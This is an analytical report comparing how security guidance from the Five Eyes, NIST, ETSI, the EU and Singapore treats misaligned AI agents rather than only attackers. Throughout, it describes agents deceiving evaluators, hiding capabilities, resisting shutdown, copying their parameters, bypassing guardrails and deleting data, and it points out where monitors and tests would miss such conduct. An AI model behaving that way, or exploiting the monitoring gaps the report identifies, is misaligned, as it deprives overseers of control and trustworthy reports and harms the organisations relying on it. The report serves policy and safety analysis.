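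Governor Gavin Newsom went further in an order of 18 September, which asked state agencies for advice on how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The Russian-language article *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI, in their submissions the next month, supported reporting of cases in which a model evades safeguards or exceeds its authority. That wording no longer requires deaths or a billion dollars of damage. But like the first condition in FISMA, it depends on authority, so it is open to the same argument about an agent that stays within its permissions.

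Newsom released the resulting recommendations in November. They would widen the range of reportable incidents and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access on 11 August, so a 48-hour rule would have required it to report by 13 August. But SB 53 sends reports to a California office. Services Australia, which needed to check its server, would have heard nothing unless the rule also required operators to tell the victim, or the state passed the report on.

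The federal definition has not changed. NIST's *Incident Response* page lists the April 2025 revision as the latest version of SP 800-61, and the agency has not yet carried out its plan for separate parts on cybersecurity incidents (Part A) and unintended actions (Part B). If it does, the July 2026 intrusion would belong in both parts. Hugging Face would use Part A for help with a break-in, and OpenAI would use Part B for help with models that had done something it never asked for.

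## Behaviour risks in the Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published by six security agencies, covers both attacks on agents and unintended actions by agents. Crowell & Moring describes it as the first guidance specifically on agents from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies give misalignment far more space than CAISI did in its January request, and they recommend measures against it. But they usually assume an attacker when they illustrate a risk or plan for an incident.

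### Five classes of risk

In their scope statement, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list risks from agents' behaviour separately from threats to agents and vulnerabilities within them. An agent's conduct can therefore count as a risk even if no outsider has exploited it. The agencies sort the risks into five classes:

- Privilege risks: an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity.
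- Design and configuration risks: for example, a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and keeps relying on an approval that is out of date.
- Behaviour risks: an agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable.
- Structural risks: a failure spreads through connected agents and tools.
- Accountability risks: nobody can work out which agent or decision caused an outcome.

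The classes of risk overlap. The office assistant that deleted signed contracts to save space is an example of behaviour risk. The case also involves privilege risk if the assistant never needed permission to delete contracts, and accountability risk if its log didn't show why it chose that folder.

### Misalignment, deception and emergent abilities

The agencies discuss behaviour risks under four headings, of which only the last, on malicious exploitation, requires an attacker.

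Under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", the guidance describes agents that find shortcuts or loopholes, such as the one that disables security updates to maximise uptime. It also lists over-optimisation, in which an agent takes its goal to extremes because nobody has enforced a limit, and misinterpretation of what people want. The heading is therefore broader than misalignment in the usual sense. It covers both the assistant that chose a terrible way to free up space and the one that misunderstood "old contract stuff".

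The guidance also discusses deception, which is more surprising in a document for security officers. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation because designers optimise them for performance on key tests. They add that this may happen "even if the evaluation is not active", which probably means that an agent may also act as if it were being tested when it isn't. They say that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, which means giving false information or hiding their capabilities and intentions. An agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint, or conceal a vulnerability it has found.

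The agencies cite no experiment or incident for these claims, so a reader can't tell how often such deception occurs or under what conditions. At first they are careful about attributing a mind to the agent, putting "awareness" in quotation marks and referring to actions that "humans would interpret as" deceptive. They later refer to hidden intentions without any similar qualification.

Emergent capabilities are abilities that designers did not program or expect. An agent may also combine ordinary tools in an unexpected order and turn a minor error into a serious one. The agencies conclude that the risks are difficult to assess fully before deployment. They also warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives. An assistant that switched off a retention setting because it interfered with its task would be an example.

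### Matching the practices to the behaviours

The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices. The agencies arrange them by stage (designing, developing, deploying and operating agents) rather than by risk, so readers have to work out which practice deals with which behaviour. The table below matches the practices to the behaviours.

| Behaviour | Most relevant practices | Answer |
|---|---|---|
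| Specification gaming | Use reward modelling and adversarial testing to detect it, with security constraints alongside performance goals | Specific, but mainly for developers |
| Over-optimisation | Set hard limits that the agent cannot override | Generic |
| Misreading instructions | Check the system's interpretation of intent before it acts; have agents stop and ask when uncertain | Specific aim, but no method |
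| Bypassing instructions and controls | Regularly test whether the agent can get past guardrails, monitors and human approval | Specific |
| Acting differently under evaluation | Vary the timing and conditions of tests | Mostly missing |
| Giving false accounts of its actions | Compare stated intentions with observed behaviour, and agents' reports with system logs | Specific |
| Hiding capabilities | Use repeated sampling and other techniques to draw out the agent's full range of skills | Specific, but partial |
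| Avoiding shutdown | Allow people to monitor and interrupt tasks | Generic; no test of resistance |
| Concealing vulnerabilities | Monitor all the agent's operations, including its internal reasoning | Generic |
| Emergent capabilities | Probe for unexpected abilities and repeat the tests throughout development | Specific |

The agencies' best-developed safeguards are against false reports. Suppose the assistant says it has archived the contracts, but the file server's log shows that it deleted them. A monitor that compares the two will find the discrepancy, provided the assistant can't alter the log. To prevent that, the agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them. However, these checks only catch false reports. The assistant in the original example truthfully reported that the drive was within its limit, so there would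 have been nothing to flag.

The same weakness affects the advice to monitor for goal drift by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline. The comparison could reveal that an assistant that summarises mail had started trying to prevent its own replacement. But an agent that games a specification keeps to the stated objective. The contracts assistant would have passed, because its objective was to free up space, as the employee had asked. The agencies also don't explain how a monitor would identify an agent's active objective. If it has to ask the agent, the check depends on the agent answering honestly.

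The guidance mentions specification gaming in only one practice, reward modelling. Developers train a separate model to score an agent's behaviour, and the agencies want the score to reflect security as well as performance. An agent that disabled updates would then lose points for leaving the server exposed, even if it gained some for uptime. This could work well for constraints that developers anticipate, but a company that rents its model usually can't retrain it.

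Such a company can give the agent explicit "do-not-do" rules, as the agencies also recommend. An incident shortly before the guidance shows why written rules aren't enough. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that an agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a start-up, in nine seconds. Crowell & Moring, apparently describing the same case, says the agent was trying to fix a problem it had met while carrying out a user's command. It had been instructed not to guess and not to run destructive or irreversible commands. The agencies pair written rules with technical limits, such as lists of forbidden commands, which don't depend on the agent's obedience.

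The agencies recommend regularly assessing whether agents can get past communication barriers, guardrails, monitors, input filters and human approval. This is the clearest sign that they take misalignment seriously. But these assessments measure an agent's ability to evade safeguards, not its tendency to do so when left alone, so a capable agent might fail them without ever being inclined to evade anything.

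The biggest gap in the guidance is its treatment of agents that behave differently in tests. Much of the guidance relies on testing, including simulated environments, isolated trials and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers or look for loopholes. If agents behave better when they detect an evaluation, a dangerous agent could look safe in all of these tests. The agencies suggest varying the timing of evaluations and the presence of other agents, but their stated purpose is to understand how this affects task performance. They don't recommend making tests hard to distinguish from real work, or comparing an agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour afterwards.

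Phased deployment, in which an organisation gradually expands an agent's access, would help a little because the agent does real work in the early phases. It could still miss a problem that appears only in unusual circumstances, such as when a drive is full.

The agencies recommend Best-of-N sampling for testing agents that hide their abilities. Testers give a model the same prompt many times and keep the best response. If an agent shows a hidden skill in one attempt out of 20, 100 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance of revealing it. Repeating the prompt doesn't help if the agent conceals the skill every time.

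The agencies recommend that people be able to interrupt an agent's task, but they do not recommend testing whether this works on an agent that is trying to keep running. Researchers had already published such experiments, including one in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism.

One of the most useful practices for the contracts company is human approval. The agencies want people to approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records. Their justification is the damage that an agent's "erroneous or unexpected decision" could do, and it doesn't mention an attacker. They also say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

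### Why attackers remain the default

The guidance introduces behaviour risks with the case of the malicious insider and the firewall logs. This is a poor example, because the harm comes mostly from the agent's excessive permissions and from a failure to check the user's authority. The uptime agent scenario, a few paragraphs later, would have been a much better example because it doesn't require a malicious user.

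Attackers also feature in the scenarios for privilege risks (the confused deputy) and design risks. The structural scenario starts with a small flaw in the software that coordinates several agents. The agents keep replanning and handing tasks to one another until the system runs short of resources, and a malicious or misconfigured tool then makes matters worse. The accountability scenario has no attacker. Several agents approve payments or update records, something goes wrong, and nobody can establish which agent caused it. None of the five scenarios shows an agent pursuing a misaligned objective.

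The agencies' vocabulary could also mislead readers from AI safety. "Rogue agents" appears under structural risks, where it means agents that attackers have compromised, for example by stealing credentials or tampering with the supply chain. The agencies also use "insider threat" for a compromised agent that an attacker exploits, whereas Mallah used a similar phrase for a misaligned agent. Someone who searched the guidance for either term would miss most of what it contains on misalignment.

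The gap with the most practical effect is in incident response. The agencies tell organisations to develop and test procedures for "agent compromise". A company that followed this literally would have a plan for an assistant that deleted a folder because of a hidden line in an email, but not for one that deleted it unprompted. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which co-wrote the guidance, used broader wording in a blog post about it, reprinted by New Business, asking for response plans that cover "failures, misuse and loss of control". This makes the guidance's narrower wording look more like habit than a decision to exclude misalignment.

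News coverage varied in the same way. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) emphasised misuse and breaches by hackers, while CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* described behaviour risks as cases in which an agent pursues a goal in ways its designers never intended or predicted. CISA's release notice (2026) named "emergent behaviors" among the new risks but did not mention misalignment or deception.

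The agencies' closing advice is the best evidence on the other side. They advise organisations to plan for agents that "may behave unexpectedly", and to value resilience, reversibility and containment above efficiency for as long as the standards and testing methods for agents remain immature. An organisation that followed this advice would keep backups and limit each agent's reach without needing to predict whether a hacker or the agent itself would cause the trouble.

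They also suggest using something simpler than an agent where that would do, or dropping low-value processes altogether. According to the British blog post, which is stricter, an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions. The guidance describes agents' decision-making as often opaque, so a strict reading of "understand" would rule out many current uses.

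The Australian Signals Directorate, which led work on the guidance, also interpreted it broadly in August, when it used the document's terms for misalignment to describe the gym booking. These agencies therefore treat misalignment as part of agent security, although their scenarios and incident response advice don't yet reflect this.

### AI security as ordinary cyber security

The agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, because AI systems are IT systems. They run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other technology. Organisations can therefore use methods they already know, such as access management, monitoring and incident response, and the agencies expect this to make governance and risk assessment more consistent.

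This is a good argument for treating hijacking as ordinary cyber security, but a weaker one for treating misalignment that way. A thief might steal an agent's password because the agent runs on a server, but that is no reason to expect existing methods to work on software that may behave differently when someone tests it. The agencies partly concede this by acknowledging that security tools have gaps, standards are immature, and governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents.

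Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* goes further and argues that existing security frameworks "are not sufficient" for agents that act autonomously and make decisions that are hard to audit or reverse. Forrester sells its own framework of 39 controls, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It also overstates the agencies' position by attributing this view to them, since they want organisations to extend their existing frameworks. Still, Forrester is right that behaviour risks require some judgement about an agent's aims, which access controls alone don't provide.

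The agencies' most promising response is to recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering, in their suggestions for future work near the end of the document. They recommend it because risks often emerge from interactions between components that each seem to work. An analyst starts with a loss that the organisation wants to prevent and works backwards to the actions that could cause it. For the office assistant, the loss would be signed contracts, and the analyst would ask when a delete command would be unsafe. This would identify a full drive as a possible cause as readily as a hostile email. The agencies recommend using the method for safety and security together, which suits misalignment well, but they address this advice to practitioners and researchers developing future standards, and a company that reads only the sections on deploying and operating agents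 will miss it.

### Advisory status and later documents

The guidance is not binding. In a disclaimer, the agencies describe it as general in nature and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. By contrast, Australian government agencies have to follow the Information Security Manual, which the Directorate also maintains, according to iTnews' *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*. In the United States, Crowell & Moring thinks the guidance could influence the mandatory security requirements that the Department of Defense plans for the AI it buys, because Congress has told the department to draw on existing cybersecurity documents as far as feasible. If the department did draw on the guidance, it could still adopt the identity checks and leave out the tests for evasion.

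The agencies do not appear to have revised the guidance by early December 2026. Their joint statement in June concerned attackers who use AI. In October, CISA and its four Five Eyes partner agencies published advice on controlling the cost and supply of AI tokens, the units in which providers measure use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* refers to the May document without mentioning an update. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert of 30 November, is about intruders who use agents to work faster.

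The closest thing to a successor to the May guidance is the set of ten practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, uses "rogue" in almost the opposite sense to the May guidance, since the practices exclude hijacked agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they run from preparation to reporting and include confirming that the operator has contained an agent before the agent resumes work. They supply much of the incident planning missing from the May document, but mainly for developers of the most advanced models.

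The October practices also correct some of the earlier advice. In May, the agencies suggested using a second agent to check new tasks against policy and having redundant agents validate one another's outputs. They didn't ask for the agents to run on different models, although copies of one model may share a flaw. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the October document warns developers not to rely solely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain the models they test. The document also calls for policies on when to take a model or a test offline. The three agencies still stress traditional security principles, but they now say that the summer's incidents raise "novel considerations" because the latest systems are agentic and have hacking abilities.

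The narrower scope of the October practices has a drawback, however. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an expert at the identity-security company BeyondTrust objects that their central distinction is hard to apply, and recommends that investigators start with the credentials an agent used. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing credentials, so it has an interest in that advice, but the objection is sound. A company that finds its contracts missing can start using the May guidance before it knows whether anyone attacked the assistant.

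## How the UK, the EU and Singapore draw the line

Britain's own AI security code covers misalignment in much less detail than the May 2026 guidance, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped write. The EU and Singapore did not sign the guidance, and each has divided the work among its own institutions. This section compares the texts by whether they cover harm without an attacker, whether they name the model's own aims as a possible cause, and whether anyone has to follow them.

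### A British code that became a European standard

The UK Government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is voluntary. It distinguishes developers, who create or adapt AI, from system operators, who run it in their own infrastructure. A company that rents a model for its AI office assistant is a system operator.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) developed the code with the NCSC and intended it from the start for use in other countries. In a press release of 31 January 2025, it said it would submit the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard, and later update the code to match. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also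 builds on earlier guidelines from the NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA. Britain and the EU therefore have much the same security baseline for AI, although their laws differ.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, from design to disposal, and treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. Most of the dangers it covers come from attackers. The introduction mentions data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. The provision on threat modelling calls for attention to "AI-specific attacks", and its three examples all need an adversary. A team could follow this provision closely and model every threat it mentions without asking whether the assistant might choose a destructive way to free up space.

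Parts of the standard cover more than attacks. Developers and operators have to design systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and an input can be unexpected without being hostile. ETSI also recommends that operators analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, and suggests data drift as one cause. Data drift can happen without an attacker, when the data a model receives in use gradually stops resembling the data it was trained on.

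None of this explicitly mentions the model's own aims. ETSI defines an AI system as one that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The assistant that deleted the contracts was pursuing a human-defined objective, so it fits the definition, but the standard doesn't describe what went wrong. A model that copied itself to another server to avoid a shutdown would fit the definition less easily, because nobody gave it that objective.

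ETSI's references cover more than its requirements do. For the principle on secure design, ETSI cites the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which treated a model's growing autonomy as a risk to track. ETSI evidently knew of such concerns but did not write a provision to address them.

Several provisions would help the contracts company anyway. ETSI's standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. An operator "shall" give the system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function, and "shall" log what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse those logs. The company could therefore conform to the standard by keeping a complete log of the deletion, even if nobody ever read it.

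ETSI's provisions on human oversight are similarly limited. Designers should make oversight possible, and they shall build technical measures to support it, but only where the organisation already relies on it to control a risk. Operators shall adapt their disaster recovery plans to "specific attacks aimed at AI systems" and should make sure they can restore a known good state. A separate requirement to maintain and test an incident management plan does not mention attacks, so a company could cover an unprompted deletion in its plan, but ETSI doesn't ask it to.

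ETSI also recommends that developers and operators support people outside the organisation, whom it calls "affected entities", during and after a cyber security incident. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list to someone else's AI assistant is presumably the kind of person ETSI meant. However, the standard's definition covers people who are "not directly affected" by AI systems, which looks like a slip for "indirectly affected". The recommendation also applies only if somebody recognises the event as a cyber security incident.

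EN 304 223 does not bind companies by itself, although national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Although it is called a European Standard, the European Commission turned to two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards that companies can use to show compliance with the AI Act. EN 304 223 is more likely to become binding through contracts, since a customer can require a supplier to meet it and ETSI has a companion document on how to assess conformity.

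### The NCSC and the AI Security Institute

The gap in the British code reflects a division of labour that ministers settled before publishing it. DSIT's *A Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, the consultation that preceded the code, included the most advanced models in its scope but added that other parts of government were "examining and addressing the risks associated with frontier AI". The code therefore covers how to secure the most advanced models, while other parts of government study what those models might do unprompted.

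A written statement to the UK Parliament presented the finished code alongside a planned law for developers of the most powerful systems. The law would also strengthen the AI Safety Institute, which has since been renamed. Parliament has not passed such a law, and the Institute has no power to regulate.

The Institute kept working on misalignment after February 2025, when Kyle renamed it and emphasised misuse. The research agenda it published three months later includes both alignment (methods for making models pursue what people intend) and control (methods for using a model safely even if it is misaligned). In July 2025 the Institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million for outside researchers.

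In practice, the NCSC tells organisations how to protect an AI system, and the Institute studies whether the model inside it might act against them. The two also work together. In September 2025, for example, staff from both wrote about adapting the practice of disclosing software vulnerabilities to AI safeguards. They focused on people who get round a model's restrictions, a problem that falls within both bodies' remits.

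The arrangement makes sense in terms of expertise, because testing a model for deception requires different skills from writing advice on passwords and permissions. But the Institute's findings have no regular route into the documents that security officers read. The company with the office assistant is far more likely to consult the NCSC than a research agenda on alignment. The best link so far between alignment research and security advice is the May guidance, in which the NCSC endorsed warnings about specification gaming and strategic deception that are missing from the British code. The government has promised to keep its code in line with ETSI's standard, so adding those warnings to the code would probably mean persuading ETSI to add them too.

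### Third parties in the AI Act's cybersecurity article

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets binding rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems, but it deals with attacked and unattacked systems in different paragraphs. High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, credit decisions and critical infrastructure. An assistant that summarises mail would not normally be high-risk unless it also did something like rank job applicants.

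The paragraph on cybersecurity requires such systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It also lists threats the technical measures should address, including poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The requirement clearly covers a third party who hides an instruction in an applicant's CV, but it does not cover an assistant that deletes applicants' files to save space, because no third party tried to alter what the assistant did.

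The list of measures ends with "model flaws", which doesn't on its own imply an attacker. Since the paragraph opens by mentioning third parties, the phrase most naturally means flaws that an outsider could exploit. A lawyer could argue that a tendency to take destructive shortcuts is also a model flaw, and that the provider therefore has to control it as a matter of cybersecurity, but I would not put much weight on this reading.

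The paragraph on robustness fits better because it applies even when there is no attacker. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when a system interacts with people or other systems, and it mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A deliberate shortcut may not count as an "error", because the assistant did what it set out to do. Either way, a provider who kept backups for robustness could recover the files.

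Article 14, on human oversight, also applies whatever causes a system to go wrong. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. The Act therefore covers systems that go wrong without being attacked, but it does so outside the paragraph on cybersecurity and without referring to a system's aims. These duties will bind providers once that part of the Act applies.

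### Loss of control in the EU's code of practice

The Act's rules for general-purpose models go further by requiring developers of the most capable ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect the models against theft and attack. A recital, an explanatory paragraph that creates no duty of its own, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

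The code of practice of July 2025 gives this much more substance. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

The code lists misalignment with human intent or values among the possible sources of loss of control, along with deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking. It also asks developers to consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities (what it can do). The security agencies' May guidance leaves out propensities and mostly recommends testing whether an agent *can* evade safeguards. The European code also tells developers to reduce the chance that a model deceives its evaluators, for example by hiding its abilities.

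The code separates safety measures, which concern the model's behaviour, from security measures, which protect the model itself. Misalignment falls mainly under safety, but the security measures also address it. The insider threats that developers have to guard against include models that copy their own parameters out of the developer's systems or commit sabotage. The code's recommended measures include running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. Here a European text does treat the model as a source of threats, much as Mallah proposed to the American government. The purpose is narrower, however, because these measures protect the developer's model and do not directly protect the files of a customer who rents it.

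Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those requirements with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

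The main limitation for ordinary organisations is that a systemic risk must be capable of affecting the EU market or society widely, and one company's lost contracts fall far below that threshold. If thousands of assistants built on the same model deleted files in the same circumstances, the developer might have to treat the tendency as a systemic risk. The EU's binding law therefore covers misalignment, but it applies to a handful of developers and to harms much larger than most companies will ever experience.

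### German, French and EU security agencies

Europe's security agencies have focused on attacks. The German information security office's *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell* (2023), which ETSI cites, explains how attackers can fool a model, extract information from it or poison its training data. ENISA published a framework of good practice the same year, before most organisations had AI agents.

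In August 2025 the German office and its French counterpart, ANSSI, issued joint design principles for systems built on language models, including agents. They based the principles on zero trust, an approach in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the network. The agencies advise against trusting a language model blindly or letting it run fully autonomously without human oversight.

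The German and French agencies' examples are mostly about attackers, but zero trust works better against a misaligned agent than many security ideas do. Under zero trust, the file server would check whether the assistant may delete this folder for this task, even though the command came from the company's own software. If the company's rules forbade deleting signed contracts, the check could stop the deletion without anyone having to work out why the model attempted it. Neither agency makes this advice binding on private companies.

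### Singapore's rogue actions

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) wrote a voluntary addendum specifically about agents to supplement its general 2024 guidelines on securing AI. According to CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the agency consulted on a draft from 22 October to 31 December 2025, and the addendum's page is dated 17 June 2026.

Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) picks out two primary risks from the addendum: rogue actions, in which an agent performs unintended or harmful tasks, and sensitive data disclosure, in which attackers manipulate an agent into exposing information. Google named the same two risks in a 2025 paper on how it secures its agents.

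Of the two main risks, as the law firm describes them, only data disclosure requires an attacker. Rajah & Tann Asia's *CSA Releases Addendum on Securing Agentic AI* attributes rogue actions to "ambiguous or malicious instructions", and people can give ambiguous instructions in good faith. The assistant that misread "old contract stuff" is therefore a clear case of a rogue action. The assistant that deleted the contracts to save space is harder to classify. It fits the broader description of an unintended and harmful task, but ambiguous instructions don't really explain it, because the request was clear enough and the problem was the method. The descriptions of the two risks don't mention the model's own aims.

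Oddly, the classification can put two leaks of the same document in different categories. If an attacker leads the assistant through a series of reasonable-looking steps that end with a contract on a public website, the leak counts as sensitive data disclosure. But if the assistant uploads the contract to a public conversion site because it can't open the file, the leak would have to count as a rogue action, since nobody manipulated the assistant, even though the contract is just as exposed. A company that planned for leaks only as data disclosure could easily overlook the second kind.

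The addendum's exclusions make its position on misalignment less clear. Baker McKenzie reports that the addendum does not specifically address AI safety, fairness, transparency or inclusion, and that it leaves out the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and scams. CAISI's January request included misaligned objectives under security, but many people would class misalignment as AI safety, which Singapore's agency sets aside. Most plausibly, the addendum covers some harmful actions by agents that have not been attacked, and leaves the study of why models take those actions to others.

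CSA recommends finding risks by mapping an agent's workflow. For the office assistant, a company would draw the path from the employee's request through the inbox, the model and the shared drive, and mark what the agent can read or change at each point. The map would show that a stranger's email reaches a model with permission to delete files, which is the route a hijacker would use. The company could then require approval before the agent deletes anything, or remove the permission. The agency illustrates its approach with coding assistants, systems that enrol new clients, and fraud detection, at different levels of autonomy.

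The agency says the map is meant to show where "threat actors" could exploit vulnerabilities. A company could also ask, at each point, what would happen if the model chose badly, and either question would draw attention to the permission to delete contracts. The method can miss what an agent does without being attacked, though, because the map shows the workflow that the designers expect. A misaligned agent may reach its goal by a route they didn't draw, such as changing the retention setting or asking another agent for help. Listing every permission the agent holds, including those the expected workflow never uses, would reveal more of these routes.

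In January 2026 another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, issued a governance framework for agentic AI. The authority regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the digital economy. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users to act responsibly.

The framework sorts risks largely by what the agent does. It lists erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment for the wrong day, unauthorised actions, such as acting without the approval that company policy requires, biased decisions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. None of these depends on an attacker. The authority accepts, for instance, that an agent may disclose private data because it failed to recognise the data as sensitive. This fills the gap in the security agency's definition,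 since the contract on the conversion site would be a data breach under the framework however it got there.

Like the addendum, the framework is voluntary. It covers the office assistant more fully than it covers a model that deceives its developers. Singapore has dealt with that problem mainly through research, notably the Singapore Consensus of 2025. The Consensus sets out an international group of scientists' priorities for AI safety research, including how to keep control of advanced systems.

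### Where misalignment sits

The table applies the three questions to the main texts, with the American request included for comparison.

| Text | Covers harm without an attacker? | Names the model's own aims as a cause? | Binds anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code and EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Partly, through system failure and unexpected behaviour | No | No, unless a contract or law adopts it |
| UK AI Security Institute's research agenda | Yes | Yes | No |
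| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes under robustness; not clearly under cybersecurity | No | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Yes | Yes | Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties bind the developers concerned |
| Singapore's addendum on agents (CSA) | Yes for rogue actions; no for data disclosure | Not in its two main risks | No |
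| Singapore's governance framework for agents | Yes | Mostly leaves the cause open | No |
| US request for information, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | No; it only asks questions |

The UK, the EU and Singapore address misalignment mainly in texts about safety, governance or research, while their security texts cover at most some of its effects. The clearest exceptions are the May guidance and the EU code's provisions on models as insider threats. The United States is unusual because it named misaligned objectives in a request that was about security from the start.

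The texts most explicit about misalignment are the EU code, which is for developers of the largest models, and the British research agenda, which is for scientists. Neither is addressed to a company that uses an office assistant. A security officer in London or Singapore who read only her own country's security text would learn to limit the assistant's permissions and record its actions, but would find much less to suggest that the assistant might look for a way around those limits.

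## Alignment terms in security language

Security writers can borrow a term from alignment research, replace it with one of their own, or use the same word for something else, so whether a text mentions misalignment depends partly on word choice. NIST named misalignment as a risk in an April 2024 draft, removed it by July, and brought it back in January 2026 as a security issue.

### How NIST dropped misalignment in 2024

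The April draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for generative AI, known as AI 600-1, lists 12 risks that the technology creates or makes worse. One of them, Human-AI Configuration, concerns how people and AI systems work together. Oddly, NIST put "misalignment or mis-specification of goals", a problem with a model's aims, under this heading, along with deceptive behaviour by AI systems, over-reliance on AI, emotional attachment to it, and misuse.

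NIST's draft briefly explained that developers or users could accidentally specify the wrong goals or rewards, so that a model would not operate as intended. It also cited an experiment in which researchers taught a model to deceive and then could not correct it with standard safety techniques. Under CAISI's later classification, that model would be closer to one with a backdoor than to an uncompromised one, because the researchers made it deceptive on purpose.

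The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, asked NIST in its response to add a separate category called Misalignment (MIRI, 2024). *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024), which MIRI posted on 1 June, defines misalignment risks as those that arise when a system's objectives, actions or behaviours don't match human values, intentions or expectations. In the response, MIRI argued that companies have strong economic reasons to build systems that plan further ahead and act more independently, which will make human oversight harder.

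NIST instead removed misalignment from its list of risks. In the final version of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) for generative AI, approved on 25 July, Human-AI Configuration covers only how people respond to AI. They may rely on a system too much, avoid it without good reason, treat it as human or become attached to it. NIST had previously described deception as something an AI system might do. The final version instead describes it as an effect on users, adding to the definition of confabulation, NIST's word for confident false output, that users "may be misled or deceived" by it.

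NIST did not explain these changes. The most likely reason is a new sentence that limits the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence and excludes "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". This could explain why NIST dropped deceptive behaviour, but it explains less well why NIST left out badly specified goals, since researchers had been collecting examples of specification gaming for years. NIST was also wary of language that makes software sound human. Both versions note that "hallucination" can do this, and the same objection applies to "deceptive".

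Anthropic slightly overstated the change when it told CAISI in March 2026 that the final version had dropped the language "entirely". An appendix still mentions "misalignment between systems and users" as something that acceptable-use policies can help reduce, and one suggested action is to use interpretability methods to "verify alignment with intended purpose". But these are passing phrases in a long document, and Anthropic is right that misalignment is no longer one of the listed risks.

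The change of US administration cannot explain the removal, because NIST published both versions under President Biden's executive order on AI, the final one about six months before President Trump returned to office. NIST named "misaligned objectives" again under Trump, in CAISI's request of January 2026. The 2024 draft had a separate heading for information security, which covered attacks on AI systems and the use of AI for hacking, but not misalignment. The 2026 request included misalignment under security, but only where the model's behaviour threatened confidentiality, integrity or availability.

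Four months later, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners used "goal misalignment" as a heading. Security agencies now use some of the alignment researchers' terms openly and translate others into security language.

### Synonyms and narrower terms

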